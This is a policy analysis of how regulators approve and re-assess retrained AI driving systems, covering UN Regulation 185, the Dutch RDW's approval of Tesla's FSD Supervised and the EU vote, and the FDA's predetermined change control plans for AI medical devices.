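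The European Commission has been looking for warning signs that appear before crashes. In October 2026 it presented research on safety performance indicators, using recordings from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. They scored each measure by its "area under the curve", the probability that it rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832.

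These scores are respectable, but they would not allow an authority to judge single events. At a score of 0.883, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes also flags about 20% of normal driving, if the ratings for both follow bell curves of equal width. Since nearly all driving is normal, nearly all the alarms would be false. The indicator is more useful for comparing averages across two releases, because a fleet-wide shift towards shorter gaps could show up within days. But the thresholds came from human drivers, and a retrained system might keep shorter gaps safely because it reacts faster, or keep longer gaps but fail to detect cyclists. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to data from the field.

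### How a collision leads to a new release

Suppose an approved robotaxi hits a cyclist who rides out from behind a van. The manufacturer reports the collision to the authority and reconstructs it. It finds that nearly all the cyclists in its test scenarios were visible from at least 20 metres away, whereas this one appeared at eight metres, so one of the arguments in the safety case was wrong.

The manufacturer could first limit the robotaxi's speed past parked vans. It then adds short-distance encounters to its scenarios, retrains the model and tests the new release on both the old and new scenarios. It revises the safety case with those results. Finally, it classifies and delivers the update through its SUMS.

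The manufacturer has the most discretion in deciding whether a finding leads to any change. Under guidance on paragraph 7.1.8.2 proposed in May 2026, manufacturers systematically analyse all occurrences, but their conclusions need not identify a corrective action, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In April, the Commission had proposed removing the word "expected" from the explanation of reportable occurrences to avoid implying an obligation. The change was also meant to clarify how monitoring and analysis connect to system updates (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

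Some discretion is sensible. If a lorry runs into a stationary robotaxi, retraining the robotaxi's model may achieve nothing. But the company that would have to pay for the change again decides first whether to make it. The authority is still in a stronger position than under Regulation 156, because it already knows about the collision and can ask why the manufacturer did nothing.

### When an approved system is updated

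Regulation 185 and its drafting history are less helpful on updates. In October 2025 the United Kingdom submitted draft provisions on cyber security and software updates, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). On 6 November it proposed an editorial change, deleting a separate paragraph on validating software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that paragraph should have been removed when the drafting group approved the October provisions. The first official draft of the regulation appeared on 10 November, and the UK submitted a revised version of its proposal at the end of the month.

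The proposal seems intended to simplify the text rather than to imply that updates need no validation. The drafters may have wanted to avoid duplicating Regulation 156. But updates would then be covered only by that regulation's loosely worded requirement for "appropriate" validation.

The 1958 Agreement's usual procedure for revisions and extensions still applies to systems approved under Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 is also one of the regulations with rules on approvals after production. If a manufacturer seeks separate approvals for new and registered vehicles, authorities should avoid repeating tests where possible.

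It is hard to determine when a manufacturer must submit a retrained release to the authority. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to assess whether existing test results still cover the vehicle. For an ADS, those results arguably include the evidence in the safety case, and almost any retraining puts some of that evidence in doubt. A cautious manufacturer would therefore submit every retrained release, but another could also defend rerunning its own scenarios, finding that each claim still holds, and recording that the approval is unaffected.

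The drafters evidently saw the problem, since their list of work for the second phase includes "system updates and thresholds". The thresholds would presumably determine how large a change must be before an authority reassesses the system. Until countries agree on them, authorities may differ on whether a manufacturer's change requires reassessment.

Changes to the operational design domain raise a similar question. An update might let a robotaxi drive at night without changing the model's weights, but the old safety case would contain no evidence about night driving. The Alliance complained in February that the draft was unclear about how to manage such changes after certification.

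There may also be a gap in coverage for small vehicles. Regulation 185 includes light four-wheelers in categories L6 and L7, which could suit delivery companies, but Regulation 156 originally left them out. Unless other rules fill the gap, the maker of a self-driving delivery buggy could need approval for its driving system but not a SUMS certificate.

### The second phase

In September 2026, GRVA drew up terms of reference for a group to continue the work. The group must deliver draft amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The original regulation will have taken about a year to go from GRVA's approval to entry into force. If the group takes until the deadline and its amendments move at the same pace, they would apply from early 2030. By then, a manufacturer that releases software updates monthly would have sent out about three dozen more.

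Guidance can move faster. At a meeting in July, experts worked through nearly 60 requests for changes to the interpretation document, and they hope WP.29 will adopt it in March 2027. Authorities could therefore receive their first applications under Regulation 185 a few weeks before the official guidance exists. A separate workshop, which first met in October, will let countries compare how they apply the rules.

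Besides update thresholds, the work list includes "software parameter adaptation". GlobalAutoRegs lists this under requirements for the driving system rather than for the manufacturer, so it may refer to settings that the vehicle changes itself, perhaps when it crosses a border. If so, it is the item closest to on-board learning. The list also includes mutual recognition of safety management systems. Governments have already disagreed about mutual recognition of SUMS certificates.

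In October the European Commission submitted candidate amendments on the SMS and ISMR that also relate to Regulation 156. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency meanwhile considered letting a supplier obtain approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model that uses the system. But they warned that companies might withhold information from one another and that it could become unclear who was legally responsible. If a model is retrained, for example, the supplier might hold the training data while each carmaker receives the collision reports.

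In a paper submitted that month, Japan noted that end-to-end systems are flexible in traffic and depend less on expensive high-definition maps. It also raised concerns that people have limited insight into how these systems make decisions, that their results can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

Each of these concerns complicates a different part of Regulation 185. If engineers cannot explain how a model decides, they cannot base much of the safety case on its design and need more test evidence instead. If the model responds differently when the authority repeats a scenario, one confirmatory run proves little. If nobody can establish why the robotaxi missed the cyclist, the manufacturer can retrain the model on similar scenes but cannot be sure that retraining has removed the cause.

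Japan suggested first identifying the issues, then discussing them and considering whether end-to-end systems need rules of their own, and only then amending the text. It did not yet propose any requirements. The terms of reference could complicate the amendment, because they call for decisions by consensus and for proposals that are "performance based and technology neutral". A rule aimed at one kind of model would be hard to describe as neutral. The drafters could instead require evidence of how much any system's behaviour varies between repeated runs, or of how often a new release fails scenarios that the old one passed. Such rules would apply equally to hand-written software, which would usually meet them more easily. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the group's first meeting, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

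## Tesla's end-to-end driving system in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has already approved an end-to-end system, though under older rules than Regulation 185. The RDW granted provisional type approval to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). In October, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after years of criticism that the company had promoted it as fully self-driving (Nieuws.nl, *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek*, 2026).

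Despite its old name, the system is a driver control assistance system (DCAS), not an ADS. The car can steer, brake, change lanes and turn at junctions, but the driver remains responsible throughout. RDW explained in April that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check whether the driver is watching the road and has hands available to take the wheel, and a driver who stays inattentive temporarily loses the use of the system. The Dutch government made the same distinction between driver assistance and automated driving in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026).

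The category depends on who is responsible, not on how well the software drives. Tesla's *Article 39*, its published case for the approval, cites an engineering standard under which the level of automation reflects the manufacturer's design intention. Tesla could therefore install a far more capable model and still have a DCAS, as long as drivers had to supervise it. Because drivers supervise the software, collision figures measure the performance of both together, and they would stay the same if a new release made more mistakes and drivers corrected them all.

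### Why Regulation 171 does not fit

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the rules for a DCAS, including how sharply it may corner and when it must ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel. In their presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) gave two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet all of these rules: engineers sometimes cannot practically hold such a system to specific limits, and traditional testing does not work well for systems whose behaviour is hard to repeat.

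An engineer can write a cornering limit into the planning stage of a traditional DCAS, but an end-to-end model has no planning stage. The manufacturer could add a check that reduces excessive steering commands, but the car may then run wide in a bend.

Tesla made a similar argument and asked for five exemptions. It wanted the system to be able to:

- start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on motorways, without asking for hands on the wheel, if the car can monitor the driver visually
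- do the same on other roads
- start a manoeuvre even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention
- exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration
- exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to match the surrounding traffic

The RDW may not have granted all these requests as written. Only some seem to follow from the use of a learned model. The cornering limit plausibly does, but hand-written software could also be designed never to prompt the driver to hold the wheel. The RDW pointed out that Ford already has an exemption for hands-free motorway driving.

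### Equivalent safety under Article 39

The exemptions come from Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval. The article covers new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. According to the text that Gouweleeuw and Mostert reproduced, the manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, describe the safety and environmental implications, take measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety", and prove this with test results. If the manufacturer meets all the conditions, the authority must grant the approval.

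The legal benchmark for the new system is the safety that the waived requirements would have provided. For the cornering limit, the natural comparison would be a DCAS that obeys it. Tesla instead showed that cars using FSD Supervised cornered at 3 m/s² or more 55–75% less often than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. This is reassuring about the system's general driving style, but it doesn't establish that a DCAS without the limit is as safe as one with it.

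The evidence for some other exemptions has similar gaps. To support the exemption for manoeuvres after a warning, Tesla reported that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America took place within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. That is still about 13 million lane changes, and the cars used the North American version of the monitoring system. For speeding, Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. This shows that the system kept up with other speeding drivers, but not that speeding was safe.

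### How the RDW assessed the system

The RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its own testing took more than 3,000 hours and included over 1,000 test runs, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD Supervised in Europe. RDW staff checked how Tesla had collected its data, and RDW data experts independently reviewed the statistical analysis.

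The Article 39 approval procedure that Gouweleeuw and Mostert described resembles the one in Regulation 185, although the system is only a DCAS. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system (SMS) across the whole organisation, then assesses the safety concept and the simulation tools. Track tests and a "driving behaviour exam" on public roads follow, then a final review of the safety concept before the decision. This is a much closer examination than an audit under Regulation 156 requires.

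Even so, 1.8 million km is a short distance for measuring crash rates. If the cars had driven it without a crash, the true rate could still have been as high as one per 600,000 km, by the rule of three. The RDW therefore had to rely heavily on other evidence, such as driving behaviour and driver monitoring.

Tesla reports that its European test fleet drove 793,000 miles (about 1.3 million km) in eight countries with no collision that it attributed to the system's performance. At the collision rates Tesla publishes for manually driven cars with active safety features in North America, the same distance and mix of roads would have produced about 0.3 major collisions and one minor one. European roads are safer than North American ones, according to Tesla's figures, so an ordinary driver would probably have had no major collision over that distance either.

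The structured tests are more informative. Tesla ran over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, and the system passed more than 99% of them with no safety-critical events. It passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, failing about 77. At that rate, a driver who crosses ten roundabouts a day would see a failure roughly every nine days. The results suggest that the system drives well but still needs supervision. A manufacturer could also repeat these tests for each release far more quickly than it could accumulate millions of kilometres.

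### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Most of Tesla's collision data comes from customers in North America. In 2025 they drove almost 2 billion miles with FSD Supervised on the current hardware. Depending on the type of road, they had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than people driving Teslas manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that this comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the complexity of the situation. If drivers tend to switch the system off in snow or roadworks, a larger share of manual miles is driven in dangerous conditions, which makes the system look safer than it is.

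The figures also combine many software releases. On local access roads, such as residential streets, cars using the system had 34 major collisions in 69 million miles from January to September 2025. In October they had 15 in 13 million miles, more than double the earlier rate, while the rate on all roads together rose by only 9%. A jump this large on one type of road would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but it is less surprising across four road types and many months. A breakdown by release would help the RDW find out whether a software change caused the increase.

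In June 2026 Reuters reported that independent researchers considered the safety statistics Tesla gave the RDW misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, replied that people could doubt Tesla's claim but that the claim had played no part in the RDW's assessment (Nieuws.nl, *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen*, 2026). The RDW also denied that Tesla supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

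In its fuller explanation, the RDW described a different comparison, between European test cars using FSD Supervised and recent Teslas that lacked the system but complied with European safety rules. This avoids the differences between American and European roads. However, the RDW did not specify whether drivers of the comparison cars were using an older assistance system, which would matter for the equivalence that Article 39 requires. It has not published the results, citing commercially sensitive information.

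The RDW's reliance on European data is consistent with its statement in April that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. But the European data cover too few kilometres to compare crash rates precisely, and the plentiful American data come from different software. Every retrained release would raise the same problem, because most of the available driving data would come from earlier versions.

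### The speed change of November 2026

The system's speed offset setting lets drivers choose how far above the speed limit the car may go. The original maximum was 50%, so on a road with a 50 km/h limit a driver could let the car travel at 75 km/h. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November the RDW accepted a cut to 10%, or 55 km/h on the same road, as part of a set of changes Tesla had requested. The update also introduced the new name on the car's display and in the manual.

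The RDW announced that it had "assessed and approved" the changes. According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), the RDW concluded that the changes would not harm the way the system operated or the car drove, and would have no unexpected effects. The existing approval still applied under the same conditions, so the RDW saw no need to amend it. The offset now also returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default.

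Tesla therefore had the RDW examine an update that needed no extension, although Regulation 156 lets manufacturers send such updates without asking. The RDW's conclusion is reasonable on safety grounds, because every speed the new setting allows was already possible under the old one. A strict reader of the regulation might still have expected at least some revised pages, since a maximum speed offset seems like the kind of value an approval file would contain.

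This makes the change unusually easy to assess. If the earlier evidence covered offsets from zero to 50%, it also covered those from zero to 10%. The RDW therefore did not need another 1.8 million km of driving to judge the effect on the software. Some uncertainty remains about drivers, who might press the accelerator themselves or stop using the system if they dislike the lower cap.

The same test would be much harder to apply to a retrained model. If Tesla retrained the model to handle Dutch roundabouts better, the car could start leaving cyclists less room at junctions even though the speed cap, controls and manual stayed the same. The RDW would need the new release's results for each driving scenario to look for "unexpected effects".

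### New versions of the model

The RDW approved software version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026). The day before the approval, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, described a future version 15 based on a model with ten times as many parameters. There seems to be no public account of how the RDW has handled new versions of the model since April, or of whether any release has required an extension.

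The tasks that Gouweleeuw and Mostert listed for after approval include assessing how software updates affect the Article 39 exemptions. This gives the RDW a reason to look at updates that a manufacturer might otherwise classify as irrelevant. But Gouweleeuw and Mostert did not specify how large a change must be before the RDW repeats its own tests.

If Tesla brought a model ten times the size to Europe, some of the original assessment would still be useful. This would include the SMS audit, if Tesla had kept the same organisation and methods, and the tests of the driver-monitoring system, if Tesla had not altered it. The track runs, the public-road tests and the kilometres driven in Europe describe how the old model drove, so at most they would help the RDW choose where to test the new one.

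Repeating the full assessment for every retrained release would be slow. The original took 18 months, and a fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 300 km a day, would need 60 days just to cover 1.8 million km. It would be more practical to repeat the fixed-route and track tests for every retrained release, and require new road data only when the model's architecture or abilities changed substantially.

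Even a smaller assessment can cause friction. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that, according to emails obtained by Reuters, Tesla pushed the RDW to scale back its review and balked at a bill of €365,000. Tesla had already put public pressure on the RDW in November 2025 with a call to its drivers on X. The RDW responded that Tesla was due to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, but did not promise that the schedule would hold. Approval came in April. The emails suggest that an authority that wanted to test every release would repeatedly have to defend the time and cost against a company that wanted to ship it, though they do not establish that the RDW lowered its standards.

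### What the incident-free kilometres show

After the approval, RDW temporarily increased the mandatory reporting frequency from yearly to monthly. In June it announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

With zero events in 24 million km, the true rate is unlikely to be above one per 8 million km, by the rule of three. This is useful evidence against frequent serious failures, but it is little evidence about fatal crashes, which are much rarer, and it wouldn't show a modest deterioration between releases.

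The result also depends on the meaning of "relevant", which the RDW did not define in its statement. At the rates Tesla reports for the same feature in North America, 24 million km would produce about three major collisions and nine minor ones. Dutch roads may be safer, and the European software is different. The RDW may also have left out collisions it did not attribute to the system, such as a lorry running into the back of a Tesla. Without a definition and a count of all collisions, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

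By late November the wording had changed slightly, with TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reporting that the RDW had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April. Under this wording, some incidents may have occurred that the RDW decided required no action.

The monthly reports would be more useful if they broke the data down by release and included counts of driver interventions, which show the mistakes that attentive drivers keep from becoming collisions. Intervention counts are also imperfect, since drivers may intervene less as they come to trust the system, even if the software has not improved.

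### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, has been the most persistent critic. Six days after the approval, it sent the RDW nine questions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for public evidence that the system improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping functions that EU cars must already have. It also asked how the RDW had tested driver monitoring, night driving and the risk of overreliance over months of use.

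The last point is difficult to settle before approval, because test drivers know they are testing a system, whereas owners may become less attentive after weeks without a problem. In June, ETSC (2026) reminded national ministers that American investigators had linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. It urged them not to recognise the Dutch approval until there was meaningful evidence from Dutch roads, and warned that Europe has no independent body to investigate such crashes.

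ETSC also cited two American investigations into FSD, one concerning red lights and the other the system's failure to warn drivers when glare or other conditions impair its cameras. The RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable, which partly answers this criticism but also weakens the case Tesla makes from American collision statistics. ETSC also had some European evidence from Dutch drivers, who had filmed the car crossing solid lane lines.

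The RDW has defended its assessment mainly by describing the amount of testing. Its conclusion also became more cautious between April, when it said continuous driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and June, when it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the standard in Article 39. ETSC's request for detailed public evidence still seems justified, especially now that other countries are relying on the same assessment.

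### The EU vote

The Dutch approval initially covered only the Netherlands, but other member states can recognise it for their own territory. Ten member states had approved the system by early November, according to 凤凰网, and Finland followed that month (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). For authorisation across the EU, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.

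Speeding became the main obstacle. Vimal (2026) reported in June that the Swedish Transport Administration had urged the committee to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called for rejecting two speed-related functions. Germany was willing to accept a maximum offset of 10% together with a new name. The November update met both of Germany's conditions but not Sweden's, because the car can still exceed the speed limit.

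Italy has also expressed support, and France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so their votes would provide most of the 65% needed.

The committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. The European Commission confirmed that the next meeting has been moved from 1 December to 15 December (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). The draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026).

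The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before it can get EU-wide approval (Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*). If those changes only restrict existing settings, the RDW can probably assess them much as it did the speed cap. If Tesla has to retrain the model, the committee would need results from the new release before it could rely on the Dutch tests.

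## Approving future changes in advance

An authority that tested every retrained release as thoroughly as the RDW tested Tesla's system would soon fall behind. Two approaches avoid this by allowing some model changes without new approval. Under a Dutch proposal of October 2026, authorities would certify the developer after auditing how it builds, tests and changes its models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead authorises a plan for a single medical device. The plan lists specific changes and the tests each must pass.

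### The Dutch proposal to certify the developer

The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through manufacturers' processes rather than through technical requirements. Under its proposal, submitted to the WP.29 informal group on AI for a meeting on 26 and 27 October, each manufacturer would have an AI management system (AIMS), a set of organised procedures that an authority could audit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these procedures would cover the data lifecycle, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in operation. With this approach, products would not need separate AI test procedures, and model updates would not need re-approval.

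The proposal's title refers to a gap between AI and "current open norms". Open norms are legal requirements whose content depends on judgement, such as the requirement for "appropriate" validation in Regulation 156. An AIMS would presumably give auditors more definite requirements to hold a manufacturer to.

When the manufacturer retrains its driving model on recordings of cyclists, an AIMS auditor could ask how it chose the recordings, whether it mixed in older data to prevent forgetting, and who had access to the test scenarios. The auditor could also ask to see the releases the company had rejected. If there were none, either the company trains its models unusually well or its tests are too easy. Regulation 156 requires hardly any of this information.

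The AIMS would complement the management systems that manufacturers already need. The SUMS would still govern the delivery of each release, and the cyber security system would still protect it. The AIMS would overlap most with the safety management system (SMS) under Regulation 185, which already covers development and testing. It might therefore be most useful for learned functions outside that regulation, such as automatic emergency braking.

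A maker of self-driving cars could then face audits of four management systems, and governments already disagree about recognising one another's certificates. Regulation 155 on cyber security partly addresses this. Under a guidance document described by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority uploads its cyber security information to a shared database at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and other authorities can comment. It repeats this whenever it updates its assessment methods or criteria. A similar exchange would help with AIMS audits, which would rely heavily on the auditor's judgement.

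The most consequential part of the proposal is its aim to avoid re-approval. At present, a manufacturer must return to the authority if a retrained model affects an approval. If an AIMS certificate replaced that step for every model update, customers could receive a new release before anyone outside the company had seen how it drives. A narrower version could exempt only updates that leave the system's function, operating conditions and limits unchanged.

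### What ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/PAS 8800 supply

The Dutch proposal follows existing industry standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. *NEN-EN-ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (Netherlands Standards, 2026) covers establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system within an organisation. Europe adopted the 2023 text unchanged in 2026.

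ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess, reduce and monitor the risks of its AI, and applies to any organisation that develops AI or uses it in its business, according to *What is an artificial intelligence management system (AIMS)?* by DNV, which certifies companies. A bank and a carmaker could therefore hold the same certificate. The standard gives organisations a ready-made structure for managing AI, but it doesn't set safety limits for products, such as how often a car may fail to brake for a cyclist.

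ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI safety in road vehicles. It complements two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which the Dutch proposal also uses. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. When a learned model misses a cyclist in heavy rain, the hazard is usually of the second kind, because nothing in the car has broken.

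According to GlobalAutoRegs, the April 2026 version of the UN AI group's risk catalogue lists 23 risks across five stages of a model's life and matches them to ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks. The risks include poisoned training data, too few test scenarios, and traffic that differs from the training data. ISO/IEC 42001 could help an auditor check that someone at the company is responsible for test coverage, and ISO/PAS 8800 could help that person decide what to consider. The authority or the manufacturer would still have to decide how many test scenarios with cyclists are enough.

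In April the United Kingdom proposed adding organisational risks to the catalogue, including a lack of independence between a model's developers and those who verify it. It also proposed adding the risk that a company's safety processes gradually degrade, which a later draft calls "process drift". Process drift is a particular danger for a system based on certificates, because a company could pass its audit in January and be skipping reviews by October to meet a release date.

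### The UN group's timetable

The United Kingdom and Germany proposed the AI group in March 2025 to review the literature, write guidance on best practices, report to WP.29 and consider whether further work was needed. The United Kingdom, Japan and the United States co-chair it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The group's main product will be a reference document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. In June 2026 WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year so the group could submit a formal version for the June 2027 session. Working documents are due 12 weeks before the session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*, so the text has to be ready by about the end of March. Small drafting groups are still rewriting the introduction and two other sections.

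The Dutch proposal therefore reached the group about five months before the deadline. Even if the group includes the proposal in its reference document, the document will not exempt anyone from re-approval. The EU's representative stressed in 2025 that the group's work should not prejudge later regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. To waive re-approval, countries would have to amend the vehicle regulations, with the usual vote and objection period.

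### How the FDA authorises a change plan

The United States already has a procedure for approving changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews and authorises together with the device.

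FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The guidance is not binding, and the current version, which has the same title, is from 2025. A plan has three parts.

The description of modifications lists the changes that the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping this list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes might include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The description also states how often updates will happen and whether every device will receive the same update.

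The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make each change and decide whether to release it. It covers:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep test data away from the developers
- what will trigger retraining, and which parts of the model may change
- the tests, statistical methods and pass marks
- how the manufacturer will deliver the update, inform users and monitor the results

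The manufacturer should compare the modified device with both the original version and the most recent one, to guard against small deteriorations adding up over many releases. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent an improvement in one area from causing an unacceptable loss in another. A scanner that detects more tumours may also raise more false alarms. Similarly, a car that brakes earlier for cyclists may also brake for shadows.

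If a modification fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should require the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the modification. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version, but does not require either.

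The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, how one might affect another, and their combined effect. It also explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks.

The authority therefore sees the tests and pass marks before the manufacturer trains the new model. Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer can choose them afterwards, as long as its general process is appropriate.

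### What falls outside a plan

An authorised plan covers only the modifications it describes, and only if the manufacturer follows the protocol when making them. A manufacturer that retrains a model as planned but uses a different test will probably need a new submission. Changing the plan itself, for example by lowering a pass mark, generally requires one too. A significant change outside the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it.

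The modified device must keep its intended use, and usually the medical conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it. The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still detects nearly as many unstable patients as before. If the retrained model meets the plan's criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

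In another version of the example, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. It must make a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A carmaker might retrain a model for city streets and find that it now also drives well on country roads. Under a comparable scheme, a plan covering only city streets would not allow the carmaker to enable the system on country roads.

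The FDA is more open to on-board learning than the vehicle rules are. It will consider plans that let software change the model automatically or let devices at different hospitals change in different ways. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such changes and discuss them with the agency first. In practice, according to *AEGIS* (2026), manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation.

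### One lung-scan device and its update

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a PCCP. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the first update under the plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Some of them work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

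Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, the company trained an additional model on the same development patients, this time including age, sex and lung capacity where available. It combined the new model's output with that of version 1, whose weights it did not change. This is more cautious than retraining the whole system, because the old model still contributes to every result. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, the software uses version 1 alone.

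The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed training data. Surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases. The new version had to satisfy two sets of criteria:

- It had to identify more than 30% of patients with IPF (its sensitivity) and correctly rule out more than 80% of the others (its specificity).
- On neither measure could it be more than ten percentage points worse than version 1, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

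Version 2 met them. Its sensitivity was 44.6%, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and its specificity was 88.0%, compared with 86.6%. The improvements were too small to rule out chance.

The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. Since each result is a simple yes or no, the published percentages imply that version 2 corrected eight of the old version's errors and introduced two new ones, a negative flip rate of about 0.7%. The plan did not limit this rate directly. The ten-point margin alone could have allowed a version that missed four more of the 83 IPF patients, so the fixed minimums were a useful second check.

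The company tested the update on the same patients it had used to validate version 1. Reusing them made the comparison precise and much cheaper than a new clinical study, but a test set becomes less reliable each time developers see the results. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will guard against this. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung capacity, so the update did not improve detection in the patients who were already hardest to diagnose.

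### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use PCCPs so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found only 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. Poor records may explain part of the difference, since the radiology researchers had to resolve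 discrepancies between the FDA's database and its device summaries for about a quarter of the devices. The true share is probably between a twentieth and a sixth, and it seems to be rising.

Most of the planned changes to radiology devices involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment, or improving the algorithm. A carmaker would want to make similar changes to a driving model. However, none of the public summaries for those devices described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance must drift before the manufacturer retrains. The confidential plans may contain more detail.

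Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One likely reason is that a plan helps only with changes the company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) makes this point about a European proposal to introduce PCCPs and adds that developers of innovative AI often cannot predict what they will want to change.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

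The United States leaves such rules to each sector's regulator, whereas the EU put one in its general AI law, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets the law's requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer can do this itself or needs an outside body.

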